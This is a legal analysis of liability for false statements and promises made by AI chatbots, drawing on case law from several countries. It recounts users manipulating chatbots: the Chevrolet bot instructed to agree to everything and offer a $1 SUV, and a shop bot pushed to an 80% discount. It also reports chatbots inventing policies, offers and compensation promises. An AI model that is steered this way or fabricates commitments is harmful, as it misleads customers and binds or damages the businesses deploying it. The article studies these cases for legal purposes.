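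The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that may produce different outputs from the same input, as most chatbots do. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated action counts as the action of "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. A clinic that rents a chatbot to take bookings would usually be that person. The law doesn't affect any claim the clinic has against the chatbot's supplier.

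An optional article covers unexpected actions. The customer can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The company couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
2. The customer knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

A company might struggle to meet the first condition for a chatbot, because language models are well known to invent things. The customer could argue that the company should have expected false offers in general, even if it couldn't have predicted this one. The company would reply that the condition concerns the particular action, and the guide supports this reading because it focuses on the circumstances in which the system carried out that action. The obvious-mistake rule in *Hartog* is simpler for the company, because it depends on what the buyer could reasonably have believed.

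The parties can agree to share these risks differently. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of May.

### The reinstated insurance policy

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected the insurer's excuse that its computer was responsible. A Kansas driver had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the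 accident or when he had received the payment.

By Monday 6 October, State Farm's claims staff knew what had happened and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. Meanwhile, another division entered his payment into a computer, which reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 45 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice to him on 10 October. On 18 November, it told him that the policy had restarted only when Dame received the cheque, about 12 hours after the accident.

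Bockhorst argued that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover. Under Kansas law, a waiver had to be intentional and made with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm replied that the division handling the policy learned of the accident too late to remove the payment from the computer, so the notice was an unavoidable result of an automatic process.

The court held that the policy covered the accident. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court combined what different employees knew, so State Farm couldn't rely on one division's ignorance of what another had learned. Dame could also have prevented the notice by reporting the accident or the time of payment.

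That sentence is broader than the decision. The court relied on the facts that State Farm knew about the accident before it posted the notice and that Bockhorst had hidden nothing from the company. The computer also followed its programming exactly, using incomplete information, whereas a language model can contradict a complete and correct document. The part of the ruling about the company's staff fits chatbots best. If employees read a transcript in which the chatbot has made a promise and let the customer go on believing it, the company will find it harder to call the promise a machine's error.

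### The trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a mistake that no one noticed while it was happening. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. That program could no longer read outside prices, and the exchange began to run short of orders.

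Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency ether could no longer cover their loans. It bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which came from B2C2's program. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of that program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when the market was nearly empty. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

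Quoine argued that the two customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of it. Under Singapore law, a mistake about a contract's terms makes it void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside if that side behaved unconscionably. Since nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

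The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he didn't, so the contracts stood. They refused to ask what the parties would have said if they had met on a trading floor, because both sides had chosen to trade without seeing the terms first. Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have let a court cancel the trades if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

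The majority's approach works for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It would be hard to apply to a price that a language model made up, because no programmer ever considered that price. Most chatbot disputes avoid this difficulty because the company made the mistake, so the customer's knowledge is what matters, and the customer read the offer before accepting it. The difficulty returns if the customer also uses an AI system to shop, since nobody on either side may have read the price. Mance's test would be easier to apply then.

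### The campus that didn't exist

In June 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about admission to a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right. According to City News Service, it then told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400), and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after he showed it official admissions documents. Liang followed the advice and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the chatbot had misled him and promised compensation.

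The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The judgment was unpublished as of February 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites the court's notice of 29 December 2025, but Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026.

The court gave three reasons why the promise didn't bind the developer. First, an AI isn't a legal person, so it can't make a binding declaration itself. Second, the chatbot wasn't the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the developer had used it to convey an intention to pay compensation. Third, Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain.

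The claim over the false information failed for separate reasons. The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, completed the required security filings, and shown evidence of its safeguards against errors. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that the false information hadn't affected any of Liang's later decisions, so he had suffered no actual harm.

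The ruling looks like the opposite of *Moffatt*, but the facts were very different:

| | Moffatt | Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | An airline's customer-service chatbot | A general-purpose chatbot |
| Subject | The airline's own refund rule | A university's campus, then compensation for an error |
| Warnings | None mentioned in the decision | On the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat |
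| Evidence of care | None | Security filings and safeguards |
| Effect on the user | Bought tickets at full fare | No change in his decisions |

Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia too, because he suffered no loss and had little reason to think that a developer had agreed to pay him 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer. If Air Canada's chatbot had promised Moffatt $100,000 for any mistake, the tribunal would surely not have enforced that promise either.

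The premise that an AI isn't a person doesn't decide such cases. Li's *Can you sue AI for lying?* (2026) summarizes the Hangzhou ruling as treating AI as a tool provided by its creator. DeMott starts from almost the same idea and concludes that the tool's output has consequences for whoever uses it. How the company uses the chatbot matters more. In the Hangzhou case, the developer offered Liang a program for finding information and writing text. An airline that loads its refund rules into a chatbot beside the booking button is using it to communicate those rules. A Chinese court could treat such an airline differently without contradicting the Hangzhou ruling, which was expressly limited to its own circumstances.

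A difference in doctrine remains. If courts took the remark about uncertain output as a general rule, no customer could rely on a language model's promise, however ordinary. The reasoning would count even against someone in Moffatt's position, whose reliance the Canadian tribunal found reasonable.

### Three promises

The best-known chatbot promise is an offer to sell a car for one dollar. In December 2023, Chris Bakke visited the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer whose chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer wrote and to end each reply by saying that it was a legally binding offer. He then wrote that he wanted a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that costs more than $50,000, and that his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and said that its reply was a legally binding offer. The dealer took the chatbot offline and didn't sell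 him the car.

Bakke would have had trouble enforcing the deal because no reasonable person would think the dealer meant it. Bakke had dictated the words "legally binding" himself, so they were no evidence of the dealer's intentions. An American court used similar reasoning in 1999 against a man who tried to claim a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered in an advertisement. The low price alone wouldn't have defeated Bakke's claim, since courts don't usually ask whether a price is fair.

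A chatbot's promise about refunds is much more likely to bind the company if it is plausible. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a customer that guests can cancel free until noon on the day of arrival, when the real deadline is 48 hours earlier. The customer books a £200 room and cancels the evening before arrival. Many hotels offer such terms, and this hotel used the chatbot to answer booking questions, so the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake. The hotel's best defence would be a booking page that showed the 48-hour rule and required the customer to accept it. If the chatbot had made the promise after the booking, the customer would have given nothing in exchange for it and might have to show that they relied on it, for example by turning down a chance to resell the room.

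A court may not enforce even a believable offer. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a California dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court held that a customer who accepted that price had made a contract, but let the dealer cancel it because the mistake was made in good faith and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable. A hotel that stood to lose only £200 would find it much harder to show that enforcement was unconscionable.

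BMW Toronto's chatbot texted Zack Giacomelli an offer of $27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW, exactly what he still owed on it, according to Guessing Headlights' *BMW Dealership's AI Chatbot Offered a Customer $27,000 for His Car*. He asked for about $28,000. The chatbot replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested they "lock it in" that afternoon, according to Tarantas News' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*. A salesperson then phoned to tell him that there was no offer and that the real price would be around $20,000.

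Giacomelli had a far better case than Bakke, because the dealer's system had made the first offer and named an exact price. The dealer could have argued that nobody buys a used car without inspecting it, so the messages only arranged a meeting. Wheelfront reports that Giacomelli roughly broke even after media pressure, and that the dealer now lets only its staff make such offers.

A customer can press a chatbot until its offer is no longer believable. In February 2026 an anonymous British shop owner asked for legal advice on Reddit about a customer who had spent an hour chatting with the bot that answered the shop's questions at night. The customer got the bot to demonstrate percentage calculations, then to apply discounts to an imaginary order. The bot offered 25% off and made up a discount code, and the customer kept pressing until it offered 80%. The customer then ordered more than £8,000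 of goods and, dev.ua reports, threatened to sue when the owner cancelled the order. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the shop refunded the customer in full.

Haggling isn't misconduct, and a customer who bargains a human manager down to a very low price may keep the deal. The hour of conversation matters as evidence of what this customer believed. Shops often give 25% off, so a customer who asked for a discount and accepted that offer would have had a reasonable claim. But a customer who steers a bot from a maths game to 80% off has good reason to think the owner never agreed to it, and the transcript would help to prove this. The *Hartog* defence would then probably succeed, though it would be weaker if the shop regularly held clearance sales at 80% off.

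### An invented rule at Cursor

Chatbots also invent terms that hurt customers. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed the company's support team and got a reply signed "Sam", which said a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI, and there was no such policy. Users shared the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

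Cursor's reply wouldn't have bound those customers, because a company can't normally take away something people have paid for just by announcing a new rule in a support email. But the reply was easy to believe because, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes, an invented policy looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel. Customers who left because of it had little to sue for, and most of the loss fell on Cursor.

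Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, publicly denied that the policy existed and blamed the support bot. He said a change meant to improve security had probably caused the logouts. He also refunded the user who had complained and announced that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails. Cursor disowned its bot's statement soon after users made it public, while State Farm waited more than five weeks to tell Bockhorst that it disputed his reinstated policy.

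## Proving fault when nobody intended the false statement

A claim over a false statement may fail for lack of fault even when the statement counts as the company's own. The association that sued over the invented doctors' titles in Hamm won an injunction without proving fault, but a customer who wants compensation for a careless statement has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. A fraud claim usually requires proof that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the law doesn't treat a model as knowing anything. When a model makes up a figure and nobody notices, the claimant has to look for fault among the people who chose, tested or used the model or checked its output.

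### The UK legal statement

Few claims about false statements by AI have reached the English courts. The fullest guidance on how judges might decide them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on unintentional harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing that explains how English law applies to new technology, published it in July 2026.

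The legal statement isn't binding law, as Morgan (2026) points out in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, and it doesn't cover contract formation or issues specific to public authorities. Judges may still follow it. Whittaker, who advised on the text, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and the taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is also head of civil justice in England and Wales. In a Sydney lecture, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), Vos summarised the taskforce's view that businesses are likely to be liable if they use a chatbot to give consumers false information that harms them.

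An AI has no legal personality, so a claimant needs a person or company to sue. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claim for negligent misstatement requires that the defendant made the statement, that someone or something made it on the defendant's behalf, or that the defendant adopted it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf. The taskforce expects the answer to depend on how the company presents its chatbot. If a retailer's website invites customers to ask a chatbot about deliveries, the retailer is presenting the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and a court would probably treat the answers as the retailer's. The model's developer probably isn't making statements to those customers.

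According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is probably not responsible for the accuracy of AI output if they merely pass it on, label it as AI output, and have no knowledge or belief about the information. An estate agent who forwards a model's summary of planning rules, marked as unchecked, might qualify. A bank would struggle to rely on this exception for an answer about its own fees, because it knows what it charges.

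### Where carelessness may lie

A model can't be careless, so the taskforce looks for careless human decisions that allowed the false output. Slaughter and May lists design, testing and deployment as the stages to examine. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline. Staff may have left last year's policy among its documents, launched the chatbot without testing it on refund questions, or kept it running after customers complained. A court can compare each decision with what a careful airline would have done.

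Some victims will recover nothing under this approach. Suppose the airline tested its chatbot on a thousand common questions, corrected the five wrong answers and read a sample of transcripts every week. If the chatbot then misstates the rule for carrying a harp, the airline may well have taken reasonable care. Unless the passenger has a claim under the contract, they would bear the loss, because "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (the taskforce, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

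The company usually holds the evidence about testing, which puts the claimant at a disadvantage. A&O Shearman reports that English courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. Offering no evidence can also hurt a company's case, as it did Air Canada's in *Moffatt*.

The careless person may be the signatory who reviewed the draft. An employer isn't vicariously liable for a model, because vicarious liability covers only the wrongs of people, but it can be liable for an employee who uses a model carelessly. The experiments on human review make that carelessness harder to prove, because the signatory could argue that most competent reviewers would also have missed the error. That argument helps the employer less, because the employer chose to rely on a check that often fails.

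### Why deceit is harder to prove

Deceit is the English claim for fraud. A claimant has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. In the classic case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus said it had the right to use steam power, but it still needed official consent, which the authorities later largely refused. The House of Lords held that the directors weren't liable because they had honestly believed the statement, even if they had been careless.

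According to Enyo Law, proving deceit in a chatbot's answer means finding a developer or user who intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and who also intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message if people were sufficiently involved in the system's objectives, limits or deployment. So if a hotel instructs its chatbot to tell every visitor that only one room is left, it can commit deceit even though no employee reads the conversations.

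The case is harder when a hotel gave no such instruction but knows its chatbot makes things up. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the manager can honestly believe that any given answer is true. But if the manager learns that the chatbot invents a room shortage in half of its conversations, and leaves it running because bookings have risen, the manager could hardly claim to honestly believe what it tells guests. No fixed error rate separates carelessness from recklessness, so much will depend on what staff learned about the errors and what they did next.

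A company can be worse off in a defamation case if no human wrote or reviewed the statement. A claimant in England generally doesn't have to prove fault, but some defences depend on what the publisher believed. Whittaker reports that several common defences won't be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The Munich court reasoned similarly about the opinion in Google's AI Overview.

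### The maker of a statement in American securities law

American securities law has dealt for decades with false statements that many people helped prepare. Rule 10b-5, its main anti-fraud rule, forbids making an untrue statement of an important fact, using a scheme to defraud, and engaging in conduct that operates as a fraud. Investors who sue under it must also prove scienter, which the Supreme Court has defined as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Appeals courts accept extreme recklessness as well.

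In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court decided who "makes" a statement. Prospectuses for the Janus mutual funds suggested that the funds discouraged market timing, a kind of rapid trading that can harm long-term investors. Investors alleged that this was false and sued the management company, which was legally separate from the funds but ran them and had helped write the prospectuses. The court held, five to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The funds had that authority, so the management company hadn't made the statements. The majority compared the company to a speechwriter, who drafts the words but leaves the speaker to decide what to say.

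Under this rule, an issuer is the maker of its press release even if a model wrote every word, and the model's supplier is not. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the maker of a false statement might not be the person at fault. He asked what would happen if dishonest managers wrote a false prospectus and fooled an innocent board into issuing it. If a model fabricated the statement, there may be no dishonest writer either.

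*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) reduced Breyer's problem by extending liability to people who knowingly spread a false statement. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets. His boss had supplied the content, but Lorenzo knew that the company had recently put its total assets at less than $400,000. The Supreme Court accepted that he might not be the statement's maker under *Janus*, but still held him liable under the parts of the rule that cover schemes and fraudulent conduct. A communications officer who sends out a profit figure invented by a model, knowing it is false, could be liable on the same basis even if the chief executive had the final say, but an officer who believes the figure hasn't committed fraud.

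### Combining what employees know

In a large company, one employee may know the truth while another unknowingly publishes a falsehood. American courts disagree about whether to combine what the two employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court approved treating the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, much as the *State Farm* court had done with the insurer. But fraud requires dishonesty, and combining what two honest employees know doesn't make their company dishonest.

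In securities cases, several courts look for an individual with a culpable state of mind. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit examined the state of mind of the officials who issued, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. The Sixth Circuit, in *In re Omnicare* (2014), also included senior managers and directors who ratify, recklessly disregard or tolerate a false statement after its release.

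In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court could infer fraud in obvious cases without identifying the liar. His example was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. The officials who approve such an announcement would know it was false. But he also thought a junior employee's mistake could end up in an executive's statement without anyone committing fraud.

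Language models don't fit these tests well. The *Southland* test examines the state of mind of whoever supplied the wording, and a model has none. The *Quoine* test is no easier to apply, because it depends on what the programmer knew. Posner's reasoning would establish fault if a company published an absurd sales figure from a model, but it would help less with a plausible figure, which executives could easily have believed.

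Under *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), an earlier Supreme Court ruling in the same case, investors suing in the United States must allege from the start facts that make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation. When AI drafted the statement, a company can often give the believable explanation that the model generated the error and nobody caught it.

Under British law, a listed company has to compensate investors for a false statement in its published information only if someone with managerial responsibilities, usually a director, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

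### Laws against blaming the AI

California and Utah have stopped defendants from using an AI's independence as an excuse. Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law was a precaution. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), no defendant was known to have succeeded with this argument, and the committee's only example of someone trying it was Air Canada.

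The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains.

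The law draws a narrow distinction. A company can't argue that it isn't responsible because the chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that it wasn't careless because it tested the chatbot thoroughly and couldn't have foreseen the false answer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply tests of foreseeability and blame to unpredictable systems. The law doesn't remove that difficulty, and it doesn't help claimants prove fraud. A company can still say that none of its staff knew a figure was false, because that denies part of the claimant's case rather than blaming an autonomous machine.

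Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking a statute that the state's consumer protection division enforces can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule covers only systems that are designed to simulate conversation with a consumer and that produce unscripted output with limited or no human oversight. A shop's chatbot fits this definition, but a press release that an employee has approved probably doesn't. The rule doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when a consumer statute requires a knowing violation.

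The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026) sets a broader rule for libel and slander, effective 6 May 2026. Defendants can't excuse a defamatory communication by showing that AI created it, whether or not it came from a chatbot. But claimants must give written notice before they sue, and a publisher that removes the content within ten days of receiving the notice owes only actual damages.

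### One false sentence under four claims

In this invented example, a communications officer at a listed company that makes water filters asks a model to draft a press release. The officer pastes in the engineers' notes, which show that the company's own laboratory found that a new filter removed 91% of lead. The model writes that independent tests found it removed 99%. The officer skims the draft and publishes it. The chief engineer knows the true result but doesn't see the release. The company sends the release to a hotel chain, which orders 2,000 filters. Investors also buy shares, which fall when a newspaper exposes the error.

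| Claim | Who sues | State of mind required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition (Germany) | A rival or consumer association, for an injunction | None | Succeeds |
| Negligence (England) | The hotel chain | Carelessness | Probably succeeds |
| Deceit (England) | The hotel chain | Knowledge, disbelief or recklessness | Probably fails |
| Securities fraud (United States) | Investors | Intent to deceive or extreme recklessness | Probably fails |

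The unfair-competition claim is the easiest to prove because the sentence is false and likely to influence buyers. The court doesn't need to know how the sentence got into the release.

The hotel chain has a strong negligence claim because the error contradicted the prompt, so the officer could have found it by comparing the draft with the notes. The company also sent the release directly to the chain, a customer, which helps the claim because English courts rarely let strangers recover financial losses caused by a statement to the public at large. Because the chain then bought filters from the company, it could also sue under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. The company would then have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the sentence, which its own notes would make very difficult.

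Claims of deceit and securities fraud would probably both fail because the officer believed the sentence. The company counts as its maker under *Janus*, but investors can't easily show scienter. Adding the chief engineer's knowledge to the officer's act might help them in a court that combined employees' knowledge, but not in one that followed *Southland*. The American securities regulator, the SEC, has an easier route because it could bring certain charges based on carelessness alone if the company was selling shares at the time.

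Small changes to the facts would make fraud easier to prove. If the officer had noticed the discrepancy and published the sentence anyway, all four claims could succeed, and the officer could be personally liable to investors under *Lorenzo*. If the officer knew that the model had invented test results in three earlier drafts, skipping the comparison would start to look reckless. If the chief engineer reported the error the next day but the chief executive left the release online because orders were rising, people who relied on it after that decision would have a much stronger case than those who relied on it earlier.

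### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

A company can be liable for fraud if its spokesperson dishonestly invents a test result, but the claimant may find no dishonest person if an AI model generated the false result. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that companies shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by replacing people with AI.

One proposal would change the law in two ways. Where necessary, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a claim against a human would require proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the law would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Courts already use such objective standards in negligence and contract law.

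Ayres and Balkin justify the change by arguing that the law requires proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness that they were threatening, because fear of punishment might otherwise stop people from saying lawful things. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. In defamation, they would treat a model as a potentially defective product rather than as a careless journalist, and would expect its designers to test it, filter harmful output and warn users.

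But the people behind an AI would pay any damages. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that these people are the real parties, and a lawsuit can frighten them. If Ayres and Balkin's second change applied to the press release, the filter company could be liable for fraud because its officer was careless. If the officer had typed the same wrong figure by hand, the mistake would have been only negligent. So a rule meant to stop companies from using AI to lower their duty would instead raise that duty.

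Ayres and Balkin's treatment of human publishers answers part of this objection. They would keep the ordinary rules of defamation, with some qualifications, for a person who prompts a model and publishes the result, because that person has intentions. If fraud law followed the same pattern, the officer's state of mind would still matter, and the new standard would apply mainly to live answers. The objection has less force for live answers, since the company chose to let a system address the public unsupervised and only has to show reasonable care. One qualification complicates this reply, because Ayres and Balkin also say that anyone who publishes model output should take reasonable steps to verify it. For claims about public figures, that could demand more than American law now does, since the law protects careless speakers who honestly believe what they say.

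The presumption of intent has a different weakness in fraud cases. A court could presume that the model intended people to believe the filter sentence, because that is a foreseeable consequence. But fraud also requires someone to know that the sentence is false or to be reckless about it, and the presumption doesn't establish either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents pursued goals persistently and developed strategies. Such a test might distinguish a sales chatbot that repeatedly lies about stock to meet a target from a model that gets one laboratory result wrong.

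In December 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have brought an objective standard into securities law. It would have replaced scienter with strict liability for violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Under such a rule, investors in the filter company wouldn't have had to prove what the officer knew, and the company would have had to explain why nobody compared the draft with the engineers' notes.

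## Wrong official advice from public bodies

A company that carelessly gives a customer false information usually has to pay for the resulting loss, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt*, but a public body can make the same mistake and owe nothing. If a benefits agency's chatbot tells a claimant the wrong income limit, the answer is the agency's own, but a statute sets the true limit, and the agency can't change it. A court that held the agency to its answer would therefore be ordering it to break the law.

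The claimant's natural argument is estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. American courts almost never apply it against the federal government.

### Two American rulings

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied for insurance from the corporation, which the federal government owned. They told its local agent, a county committee, that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

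The Idaho courts ruled for the farmers because a private insurer would have had to pay. The Supreme Court accepted that point, and accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, but reversed the ruling by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it. A limit on a federal agent therefore binds everyone, unlike Edison's secret limit on its agent in *Kidd*, which didn't bind the singers. The limit on the committee was also public in law, because the corporation had printed its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that farmers couldn't be expected to read that journal.

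The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) gave the rule a constitutional basis. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus. Until 1982, he would have lost the pension after earning at least 80% of his old job's current pay for two years running, but Congress then reduced this to one year. When Richmond got the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him an official form from 1981 that also stated it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. A chatbot that retrieved the same form from its document store would give the same wrong answer.

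An appeals court ordered the government to pay, and the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kennedy relied on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only as a law provides. Congress had set money aside for pensions that met the statute's conditions, and Richmond's didn't. If wrong advice could create a right to payment, Kennedy argued, officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could defeat it by telling people it didn't apply. He also feared collusion between officials and claimants, and endless lawsuits over real and imagined advice. He thought agencies facing liability would give less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

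Richmond couldn't have won damages for carelessness either, because the statute that allows many negligence claims against the federal government excludes misrepresentation.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a red herring. He said Congress had already provided money for the pension programme, and the dispute was about the rules for running it. Justice Marshall dissented, pointing out that lower courts had been hearing estoppel claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public funds. The court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in a case that didn't involve public money, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

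### Legitimate expectation in England

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, English courts can sometimes make a public body keep a promise if breaking it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients a home for life at Mardon House, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. The judges gave weight to how much the promise mattered to the patients, how few people had received it, and that keeping it would cost the authority only money.

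In *MFK Underwriting* (1989), a tax case, Lord Justice Bingham set strict conditions for relying on an official statement. He said the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". He also expected a taxpayer who wanted to rely on an informal answer to disclose all the relevant facts and make clear that he wanted a considered ruling. Someone who types one line into a chatbot has done neither, and a notice above the chat saying that answers may be wrong could count as a relevant qualification.

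Legitimate expectation can't make a public body act outside its powers. In *Begbie* (1999), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce assurances about funding for school places because doing so would have contradicted a statute. Richmond would therefore probably have lost his pension claim in England too, if the statute left the pension office no choice. The doctrine helps most where officials have discretion, such as whether to waive interest on a late tax bill.

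English claimants can instead sue a public body for negligent advice in some circumstances. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council*, a case from the 1990s, the owners of a guest house won damages after a council inspector made them carry out building work that the law didn't require. Such damages compensate only for the loss and leave the statute the official misstated intact. The American statute rules out damages of this kind.

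### The unread tax letter

The doctrine of legitimate expectation applies only if the public body has said something it must answer for. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, the tax office successfully argued that its letter didn't record any decision on the point in dispute.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, phoned Pintarich in early December. According to Celantano's notes, they agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that once he paid, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

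Celantano typed some details into a program that produced letters from templates. He didn't read the letter before it went out on 8 December under a deputy commissioner's name. It said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and that "this payout figure" included interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. The office then told him he still owed the interest, which had reached $344,604.90 by May 2015. A year later, the office cancelled part of the debt, partly because its letter had misled him.

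Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't reverse that decision. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between act and conclusion was "unlikely to arise very often".

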